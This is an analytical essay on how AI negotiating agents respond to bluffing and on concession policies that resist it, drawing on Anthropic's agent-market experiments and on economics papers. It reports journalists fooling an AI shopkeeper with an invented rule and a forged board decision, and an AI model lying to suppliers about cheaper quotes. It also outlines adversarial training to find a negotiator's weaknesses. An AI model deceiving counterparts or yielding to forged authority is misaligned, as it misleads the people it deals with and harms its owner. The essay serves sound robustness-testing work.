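Some employees asked their agents to bargain in a friendly way, while others asked for aggression. One told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and pick out the aggressive instructions. Sellers who gave them got about $6 more for the items they sold, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions didn't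 pay less.

This adjustment is right if aggressive sellers asked for more because they owned better things, since the $6 then had nothing to do with bargaining. If they asked for more for similar things, the $6 may be an anchoring effect, and the adjustment removes some of what hard bargaining achieved. The experiment can't separate these explanations because people chose their own instructions. Either way, it offers no sign that an agent gained by being tough after its opening offer.

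The model made a clearer difference. The last column of the table gives a rough 95% range for each effect, calculated from Anthropic's estimates and p-values.

| Comparison | Estimated effect | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive seller: chance that an item sells | +5.2 points | −8 to +18 points |
| Opus seller: chance that an item sells | +6.6 points | 0 to +13 points |
| Aggressive buyer: price paid | +$0.56 | −$3.30 to +$4.50 |
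| Opus buyer: price paid | −$2.45 | −$4.40 to −$0.50 |

The average price was about $20, so an Opus buyer saved about 12%. An Opus seller got about $2.68 more for the same item. These estimates are more precise than those for instructions because Anthropic assigned the models at random and many people had Opus in one market and Haiku in another.

Anthropic's figures don't quite establish its conclusion that the model mattered much more than the instructions. They are consistent with an aggressive buyer saving $3, which is more than the estimated saving from using Opus, or paying $4 extra. With only 69 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit from bargaining hard.

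The stronger model's advantage also didn't necessarily come from resisting pressure. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 because several buyers bid up the price. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby, and a buyer negotiated it down to $35. The difference in asking prices accounted for $20 of the $30 gap, and competition between buyers added another $5.

One exchange in the all-Opus market closely resembles our example. An employee had asked his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and the agent announced that it had up to $100 for a bike. A seller's agent asked for $75 for an old folding bike. Although it had already revealed that it could pay more, the buyer's agent protested that it didn't have much and offered $55. The seller's agent suggested splitting the difference, and they settled on $65. Since the price was halfway between the two offers, there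 is no sign that the protest lowered it, though it might have made the seller's agent more willing to compromise. When Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer, it got only $38.

People with weaker agents didn't notice that they were doing worse. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. A company therefore can't rely on complaints to find out that its negotiator concedes too much.

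### A market for books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) describes a more controlled experiment without prices. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and had a five-minute chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded the books on an open floor. The employees also ranked ten books so Anthropic could score how well the agents had represented them.

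Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish article about Anthropic's talks with law firms on how agents should negotiate, gives more of the results, which came from 201 participants. Half the agents were told to be ruthless, while the other half were also to make sure everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents scored 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing Haiku with Opus raised the score by about 0.12, roughly six times as much.

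If the scale ran evenly from a person's least favourite of ten books to their favourite, 0.02 would be about a fifth of one place in the ranking and 0.12 about one place. Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model mattered more than the instructions. This is stronger evidence than Project Deal, where each person's instructions stayed the same in all four markets. But Anthropic sells both models and recruited its own staff, so an independent replication would be useful.

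Ruthlessness may have gained so little partly because the agents didn't know their owners' tastes well enough. Anthropic found that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked this information, not because they traded badly. An agent's ranking of the books matched its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent that could always win whichever of two books it fought for would therefore get the one its owner preferred 61% of the time, 11 percentage points more often than chance. If it knew its owner's taste perfectly, it would gain 50 points over chance. With as little information as these agents had, even unlimited bargaining power would provide only about a fifth of its potential benefit.

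Swapping books also involves less conflict than haggling over a price, because someone who wants a thriller and someone who wants a cookbook can both get what they want. When our seller lowers its price for a flexible buyer, its profit falls by the amount the buyer saves. The 0.02 therefore isn't a good estimate of what insistence would earn against our seller.

### Why people succeeded where tough agents gained little

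People found ways to exploit Claudius within days, but instructions to bargain hard gained agents very little. Part of this difference comes from how Anthropic reported the trials. Its accounts of the shop describe the approaches that worked but not how many failed, while its results from the agent markets are averages over all deals.

If each attempt to talk our seller down to 60 has a 5% chance of success and 70 flexible buyers try once each, there is a 97% chance that at least one succeeds. A report on the trial could then truthfully describe a seller that gave in, but the average saving would be only 2 per buyer, which a small study could easily miss. The average saving could grow much larger if the successful buyer has found a phrase that always works and tells the others.

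Employees and journalists were well placed to learn in this way because they shared a Slack channel with Claudius, could see what had worked for others, and came back for weeks or months. The owners in Project Deal gave their instructions once and couldn't change them during the week of trading. Anthropic got more data by re-running the book market dozens of times, but as far as it reports, the agents didn't carry successful tactics from one run to the next. These experiments measured the effect of telling an agent to be tough, before anyone had much chance to learn which kind of toughness works.

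The tactics also differed. The journalists had their biggest successes with an invented rule and a forged board decision, which are quite unlike a firm demand for a lower price. An agent told to bargain hard has no particular reason to try such deceptions. In the MIT competition, where people could refine their prompts for bargaining, dominant agents got more from each deal but reached fewer deals.

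Agents in Project Deal could also trade with someone else. Over 500 items were on offer, and a seller facing a stubborn buyer could wait for another. Heggedal and colleagues found that people with a good alternative were less likely to imitate obstinate players, and having alternatives may have protected these agents in the same way. Claudius had other customers too, but it could issue any number of discount codes, so refusing one customer didn't help it sell to another.

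Newer models may be better at resisting pressure. The first office shop ran on Sonnet 3.7, while Project Deal used models from a later generation, and Sonnet 4.5 held its prices in the newsroom for a time. Anthropic never tested an old and a new model with the same controls and equally determined customers, so we can't separate this explanation from the others.

The participants' motives also matter. Employees knew they would meet their trading partners at the office, and one told his agent that he wanted colleagues to think of him as "nice and not a haggler". Anthropic notes that it didn't make the marketplace especially competitive, and that agents dealing with corporations might face very different incentives. A business that buys from the same AI seller every day has more to gain from testing the seller's weaknesses than a colleague selling a used bike, and far more opportunities.

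## Concession policies that hold up against bluffers

A customer who buys from the same AI seller every week will eventually learn what makes it lower its price. A policy that holds up against bluffers must therefore make money even when buyers know exactly how it works and respond in whatever way suits them best.

### Fixed prices

The simplest policy that holds up against bluffers is to name one price and refuse to negotiate. Nothing a buyer says or offers will lower the price, so a buyer willing to pay it has no reason to bluff. Riley and Zeckhauser (1983), in *Optimal Selling Strategies*, prove that no form of haggling earns a seller more on average, under two main conditions. The seller must be able to commit to a policy before meeting the buyers, and the buyers must be risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain.

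Haggling is attractive because it lets a seller charge some buyers more than others. In the scheme described earlier, anyone who insists has a chance *x* of getting the good for 60 and otherwise gets no deal, while buyers who don't insist pay 100 − 40*x*. Sales to constrained buyers add 6*x* to the seller's average profit, but the price cut that stops flexible buyers from insisting costs 28*x*. Average profit is therefore 42 − 22*x*, which is highest at *x* = 0, a fixed price of 100. If more than two thirds of buyers were constrained, profit would rise with *x*, and the seller should set *x* to 1 and charge everyone 60. Because profit is linear in *x*, either 0 or 1 is always at least as good as any value in between.

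Riley and Zeckhauser extend this argument to any range of valuations and any bargaining format the seller can commit to, including alternating offers and prices that change at random. In each format, a buyer's chance of getting the good can't fall as their valuation rises, or some buyers would gain by behaving like others. The seller's profit is a weighted sum of these chances across valuations. It is highest when everyone above some valuation is certain to buy and nobody below it buys, which a fixed price achieves.

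The cost is the lost trade with constrained buyers, worth 6 per buyer on average.

A seller with a fixed price may never learn how large this loss is, because the buyers it turns away leave. Riley and Zeckhauser suggest a cheap way to learn what they would have paid. After a refusal, the seller invites the buyer to name a price and accepts it with a tiny probability that rises with the bid. If the probability is proportional to the bid, a buyer does best to bid half what the good is worth to them.

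Suppose our seller charges 99.9 and, if the buyer refuses, accepts a bid of *m* with probability *m*/30,000. Constrained buyers bid 30, and the seller accepts one in 1,000 of these bids. A flexible buyer who refused the 99.9 price would bid 50 and gain about 0.08 on average, which is less than the 0.1 they gain by paying 99.9 at once. The scheme costs the seller about 0.07 per buyer. Riley and Zeckhauser call it mainly "a theoretical nicety", since people with so little at stake may bid carelessly or refuse to play.

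### When a fixed price isn't best

Sellers with little stock are one exception. Riley and Zeckhauser describe a seller with one item and two possible buyers. Each buyer has a 25% chance of valuing the item at $50, a 50% chance at $75 and a 25% chance at $100. If the seller can't go back to the first buyer, it should ask the first for $75 and the second for $50, which earns $68.75 on average. If it can go back, it should ask the first for $87.50 and the second for $75, then offer the item to the first for $50 if both refuse. This earns $73.44 on average.

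The first buyer knows that a discount may come, but also that the second buyer will probably take the item before then, so refusing carries a real risk. The seller gains nothing by returning to an earlier buyer if the supply of buyers is unlimited and their valuations follow a known pattern.

Buyers who dislike risk are another exception. *Possibly Final Offers* shows that a seller can gain by making an offer that may or may not be its last if keen buyers are risk-averse, but not if they are risk-neutral. In our example, suppose that flexible buyers judge every gain by its square root, so they like a certain gain of 10 as much as an even chance of gaining 40. The seller's profit is then 42 + 6*x* − 28*x*², which peaks at about 42.3 when *x* is about 11%. That is a very small improvement, and an AI agent that makes hundreds of small purchases for its owner has little reason to be risk-averse.

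Riley and Zeckhauser's model also leaves out differences in how much buyers mind waiting, which can make delay an informative signal.

Commitment is the hardest condition to meet. Riley and Zeckhauser give the example of a motorist who walks into an antique shop on a back road and refuses the owner's first price. The owner can't plausibly say that a discount would ruin the shop's reputation, so they haggle. Large stores with reputations can hold their prices more easily, and Riley and Zeckhauser suggest that this is one reason such stores post prices.

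An AI seller that belongs to a large company is more like the store, especially if the company gives the software no way to grant a discount. The company may still be tempted to let it make concessions. Riley and Zeckhauser remark that the ideal policy, for sellers who "can get away with it", is to claim to be inflexible but give way when a sale is at risk. An antique dealer might manage this for years, but a widely used AI seller probably can't, since its customers can tell each other what worked.

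### Checking some of the claims

A seller can keep selling to constrained buyers if it checks some of their claims. Suppose our seller concedes to 60 when a buyer claims that limit, but audits a share *a* of the claims. A bluffer who is caught pays 100 and loses future trade with the seller that is worth *F* to them. Bluffing saves 40 if no audit takes place, so flexible buyers stay honest if

(1 − *a*) × 40 ≤ *a* × *F*, or *a* ≥ 40 / (40 + *F*).

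If *F* is 60, the seller needs to check 40% of claims. Only constrained buyers then make the claim, so the seller checks 12 buyers in 100. It earns 48 per buyer before the cost of checking, and still earns more than it would with a fixed price if each check costs less than 6/0.12 = 50.

| Value of future trade to the buyer | Share of claims to check | Cost per check at which auditing stops paying |
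|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20 |
| 60 | 40% | 50 |
| 160 | 20% | 100 |
| 360 | 10% | 200 |

A company with long-standing customers can check claims much more carefully than one that sells to strangers. But a penalty for bluffing works only if the seller recognises a caught bluffer who comes back. An AI agent that can open a new account in seconds may lose almost nothing by being caught.

The seller also has to keep checking claims after buyers stop bluffing. If auditing works, every claim is true and each check spends money to find nothing, so a manager looking at the results would want to stop. Buyers would start bluffing again once they noticed the checks had ended.

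A seller that decides claim by claim checks only when checking earns more than either conceding or holding at 100. Before its cost, a check gains 40 over conceding if the claim is false and 20 over holding if the claim is true. Checking can beat both only if it costs less than about 13.3, and the share of claims that must be true depends on the cost. At a cost of 5, checking is worthwhile when between 25% and 87.5% of claims are true, but just below 13.3 the share has to be very close to two thirds. If a check costs 20, a seller that has committed to auditing earns 48 − 0.12 × 20 = 45.6 per buyer, while one that hasn't will never check and earns 42. Commitment matters less when checks are cheaper. At a cost of 5, the committed seller earns 47.4, while the uncommitted seller earns about 46.3 because it tolerates a few bluffers.

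A company could commit to checking a fixed share of claims by having a program select them at random and an outside auditor confirm the share checked. It must also refuse business from the bluffers it catches, even though the lost sales make it tempting to waive this penalty.

Mistakes make auditing more expensive. Suppose the check wrongly exposes one constrained buyer in ten as a bluffer, and that buyer also loses future trade worth 60. A constrained buyer gains nothing from a price of 60, so they would rather stay silent than risk this. To keep them, the seller has to lower the discounted price to about 57 and check slightly more claims. Auditing then stops being profitable once a check costs about 40, rather than 50.

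A more basic difficulty is that nobody can look up a person's limit. The seller can check only something related to it, such as a rival's offer, a student card or a company's spending rules. Such evidence doesn't have to be perfect. If 80% of constrained buyers and 10% of flexible buyers have a student card, a discount to 60 for cardholders earns

0.3 × 0.8 × 20 + 0.7 × (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20) = 44,

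which is still better than 42.

Claims about rival offers are the most obvious to check. Dagens' *An AI was put in charge of a simple vending machine* reports that Claude Opus 5, running a simulated business for Andon Labs, lied to wholesale suppliers about having cheaper quotes. A supplier could have asked to see the quote and confirmed it with the rival. The confirmation is essential because a forged document fooled Anthropic's shopkeeper in the newsroom trial.

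### Concession schedules set in advance

In many markets, neither side can impose a fixed price, and a negotiator that never concedes will miss deals. A negotiator can instead decide before the conversation how its offers will change, so that nothing the other side says affects them.

Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, developed the standard version while working on software agents that negotiated over services within British Telecom. A seller with a deadline of *T* rounds charges, at round *t*,

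price = lowest price + [1 − *α*(*t*)] × (highest price − lowest price),

where, in the simplest case, *α*(*t*) = (*t*/*T*)<sup>1/*β*</sup>. The number *β* sets the shape of the curve. When it is below 1, the seller holds firm until near the deadline, which is called a Boulware tactic. When it is above 1, the seller concedes early. The table shows our seller moving from 100 to 60 over ten rounds.

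| Shape | Price after 5 rounds | Price after 9 rounds | Price after 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boulware (*β* = 0.2) | 98.8 | 76.4 | 60 |
| Linear (*β* = 1) | 80 | 64 | 60 |
| Conceder (*β* = 5) | 65.2 | 60.8 | 60 |

A buyer gains nothing by telling such a seller "60 is my limit", but a flexible buyer can still get the good for 60 by silently refusing nine offers. If buyers lose nothing by waiting and know the deadline, the seller earns 20 from each of them, the same as if it had believed every bluff. Ignoring what buyers say therefore doesn't protect a negotiator against firm offers.

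Faratin and colleagues tested these tactics against one another in simulations. With long deadlines, the Boulware tactics got good prices when they made a deal but made far fewer deals than the others. Roughly linear tactics did best overall. When agents were charged for each message, the early conceders did better than the Boulware tactics because they finished sooner. That advantage matters less to modern agents, which can exchange messages very cheaply. The simulations matched each tactic with a fixed mixture of others, so they don't show how it would do against an opponent that had worked out the tactic's concession schedule.

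### A freight broker whose prices come from code

Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026) adapt these curves to freight brokerage in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*. A freight broker hires trucking companies, or carriers, to move its clients' loads. The broker is the buyer, so it starts with a low rate and moves up, and a firm carrier is one that holds out for more. For each load, a pricing model supplies a minimum rate, a maximum and a target, which was halfway between them in the tests.

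A formula sets all the broker's offers, and a language model, if the company uses one, only puts them into words. The broker concedes more slowly when there is more money to save, because the formula sets *β*, which controls the speed of concession, to 3 divided by the percentage gap between the minimum and the target. Halfway through a ten-round negotiation, the broker has moved 79% of the way to its target if that gap is 1%, but only 10% of the way if it is 10%.

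The broker's target can change during a negotiation, for instance when fuel prices jump. A simple formula might then produce an offer lower than the last one, which carriers would see as bad faith. Nguyen and colleagues prevent this by finding the point on the new curve that matches the last offer and continuing from there. If the new target is below the last offer, the broker repeats that offer.

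Because the broker never withdraws an offer, a carrier can refuse one and wait without worrying that the next will be worse.

The next table shows results from a test in which the carriers were simple programs, with 45 negotiations for each type. The carrier's share is how far the agreed rate rose from the broker's minimum towards its maximum. The fourth column counts failed negotiations as zero.

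| Carrier | Deals | Carrier's share per deal | Carrier's share per negotiation | Deals with a free language-model broker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 100% | 19% | 19% | 98% |
| Holds out until near the deadline | 100% | 34% | 34% | 97% |
| Opens very high, then moves slowly | 24% | 62% | 15% | 61% |
| Hardliner | 4% | 59% | 3% | 33% |

The carrier that held out got almost twice as much as the cooperative one and never lost a deal, because it settled after 8.6 rounds on average instead of 4.3, when the schedule had reached a higher rate. The formula doesn't use the carrier's words, and the carrier's opening price couldn't change the broker's offers either. A carrier that knew the schedule could do even better by waiting for the last round and taking the target rate, which is 50% of the range.

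The hardliner did badly largely because of the test's design. The hardliner walked away after eight rounds unless the broker had reached 60% of the range, and the broker normally stopped at 50%. The broker lost many worthwhile deals this way, because 60% was still below its maximum. Our seller also loses worthwhile deals when it turns away constrained buyers.

The last column shows a 20-billion-parameter language model that set its own prices. It made many more deals with the two toughest carriers but saved less on each deal. Its prompt allowed it to pay up to the maximum and told it to concede faster near the deadline, so the extra deals aren't clear evidence that firmness persuaded it. If failed negotiations count as zero, the formula saved about 44% of the range per negotiation and the language model about 45%. The formula's advantages were therefore practical, such as low cost and prices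 that a company can explain afterwards.

The separation also gives some protection against prompt injection, since a hidden instruction in a message can't change the formula. However, whatever reads the carrier's price from that message could still misread it. The formula is immune to verbal insistence by design, but the study didn't test it against persuasive opponents, because the carriers were programs that made offers according to a rule.

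Nguyen and colleagues also ran the formula against carriers played by a language model. These carriers reached deals in 76% of negotiations, compared with 64% for the simple programs. The hardliners among them reached deals in 53%. Language models told to act tough were less extreme than programs written to be tough. All the loads were synthetic, and nobody trained a carrier to exploit the formula.

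### Matching the other side's concessions

A negotiator can also concede only as much as its counterpart does. A buyer who repeats the same offer then gets the same price back, so insisting doesn't lower it. Faratin and colleagues recommend this kind of imitation to protect agents from exploitation when they aren't under much pressure to reach a deal.

But if both sides wait for the other to move, they reach a deadlock. Nguyen and colleagues tested a more generous version in which, when the carrier barely moved, the broker had a 30% chance of giving up 15% of its remaining room. This produced deals with 26% of hardliners, more than any other formula did, but with only 6.5% of the carriers that opened high and moved slowly.

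The generosity brings back some of the reward for refusing. If our seller used this rule with 60 as its lowest price, ten flat refusals would lower its price from 100 to about 85 on average.

Matching is also vulnerable to anchors. If the buyer opens at 20 and rises by 40, our seller comes down by 40 from 100, and they meet at 60. Matching percentages is worse. When the buyer goes from 20 to 25, the rule used by Faratin and colleagues multiplies the seller's price by 20/25, so a concession of 5 brings the price down from 100 to 80. In their simulations, buyers did better than sellers partly for this reason.

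### Signed mandates

Agents could also carry documents that state what their owners have authorised. Several outlets described this idea in October 2026, following the Financial Times' *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (2026). According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, Anthropic has considered giving each agent a digitally signed document confirming what its user wants and which rules apply to it. The Insider says the documents would record the agent's powers and limits. The information comes from unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment and has not announced such a product.

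Realtid compares such a document to a power of attorney. Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* compares it to a mandate in French civil law, under which a representative can act only within the authority they were given. The article notes that the comparison is limited because an AI agent isn't a legal person.

A digital signature can show that the holder of a particular key approved a text and that nobody has altered it since. If the text reads "do not pay more than 60", the seller learns that the agent has no authority to pay 70 at the moment, but not what the owner could afford. A flexible buyer can sign the same sentence just as easily, and without lying, because it is an instruction and not a statement of fact.

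The document's importance depends on whether the owner can change it. If they can sign a new one a minute later, it is only a more formal way of saying "60 is my limit". If they can't, the buyer really is constrained, at least for this negotiation. That could be worse for our seller than bluffing. Once every flexible buyer has an unchangeable mandate for 60, the seller earns 20 by conceding and nothing by holding.

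The seller can avoid this by committing first. If it has already fixed its price at 99 and buyers know the price won't change, a flexible buyer who signs for 60 gives up a gain of 1. Riley and Zeckhauser assume the seller can usually move first because it is the more permanent participant. A large buyer that deals with many small sellers may be able to reverse the order.

Mandates could be more useful when combined with audits. They could link an agent to a lasting identity, so that losing future trade would be a real penalty. They could also include statements of fact from someone other than the buyer. For example, a company could certify that its staff need approval for any purchase above 60. The seller would then know that a higher price requires approval, but not whether the company would grant it.

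Another possibility is to certify the agents themselves. According to Realtid, Anthropic's researchers suggest that AI agents may need something like the licences that human brokers and advisers must obtain, plus a test of whether an agent has understood its client. That would mainly protect the client. Even an agent certified never to lie to the other side could pass on a bluff, because its owner could give it a false limit of 60, which it would repeat in good faith.

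### Testing a policy before buyers do

To find out whether words alone move its negotiator, a company can run the test described earlier, in which the buyer's offers stay the same and only the wording becomes firmer. The test needs many negotiations, but software can run them cheaply. If prices typically vary by about 15 from one negotiation to the next, the company needs nearly 900 negotiations with each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2. A difference that small is worth detecting because, if every flexible buyer learned to use the firm wording, our seller would lose 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 per buyer.

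Test conversations should also vary in length, since a negotiator that holds out for six messages may give in after 100. The opponents should vary too, because a company that tests its seller only against weak buyers will probably overestimate how well it negotiates. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that in Project Deal, sellers using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged $24.18 when the buyer used the weaker Haiku model, but $18.63 when the buyer also used Opus.

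These tests find only the weaknesses that the testers think of. Clubic reports that Michelle Vaccaro, who ran the large MIT competition between negotiating agents, told the Financial Times that different tactics work against AI agents than against people. Standard haggling tactics are therefore a poor guide to what will work against an AI seller.

Next, the company can automate the search for weaknesses by keeping its negotiator fixed and training an opponent against it. The opponent is rewarded for every unit it saves and can say or offer anything. If our seller earns 46 per buyer from ordinary customers but 31 when the trained opponent plays the flexible ones, its exploitability is at least 15. It could be higher, because training may not have found the best response.

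The company can then replace the trained opponent's messages with neutral ones and leave the opponent's offers unchanged. If profit returns to 44, most of the weakness came from how the seller responded to words, and a formula that ignores them would help. If profit stays near 31, the seller gives in to patience or low offers, and the company needs to change the price schedule.

After each change to the policy, the company should train a new opponent from scratch. The old opponent learned to exploit the old policy, so it might fail against the new one only because the phrase it relied on most no longer works.

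The test should also include truthful constrained buyers, because a seller that always charged 100 or refused to sell anything would pass every test of exploitability. The company needs to know how much its negotiator earns from the trained opponent and how many of these buyers it still serves. The test should include stubborn opponents too, since the trained buyer that did well against ordinary sellers accepted poor terms from unyielding ones.

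### When the claim is true

A negotiator that resists bluffers may fail people who really can't pay more. In the example, constrained buyers gain nothing from a price of 60, so a refusal doesn't hurt them. In reality, many would gain a lot from an affordable price, and if the good is electricity or a phone line, a refusal can do serious harm.

One reply is that believing everyone is a very expensive way to help constrained buyers. If all flexible buyers bluff and the seller always concedes, its profit falls from 42 to 20 per buyer, a loss of 73 for each constrained buyer it serves. If the seller could identify those buyers, giving them the good for free would cost only 40 each. Most of the discount goes to people who could have paid the full price. The policy also rewards lying, since any flexible buyer who is honest still pays 100.

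This is a good argument against rewarding insistence, but the seller can still serve constrained buyers by offering a version that flexible buyers have no reason to prefer. Suppose a basic version also costs 40 to supply and is worth 60 to constrained buyers but only 65 to flexible ones. The seller charges 60 for the basic version and 95 for the full one. Flexible buyers gain 5 from either version, so if they choose the full one, the seller earns 0.7 × 55 + 0.3 × 20 = 44.5. This beats a fixed price of 100 as long as flexible buyers value the basic version at less than about 68.5. Buyers don't have to prove their constraints, but the plan fails if constrained buyers need the features that the seller removed.

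Discounts based on evidence are more direct, but they exclude people who can't or won't provide it. Someone with irregular work may have no payslip, and someone else may not want to show a seller their bank statements. If a quarter of constrained buyers can't document their limit, and the seller audits 40% of claims at a cost of 5 each, its profit falls only from 47.4 to about 46.1 per buyer. The seller therefore has little financial reason to notice these people, who are often the ones in the most difficulty.

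The company could let staff review cases that lack the usual documents, and check some of their decisions. It could also budget for granting some claims without evidence. If it concedes to a random 10% of claims and every flexible buyer bluffs, it loses 2.2 per buyer and serves a tenth of its constrained customers. Bluffers would take most of these discounts too, but the company would know the cost in advance, and buyers could not raise it by insisting.
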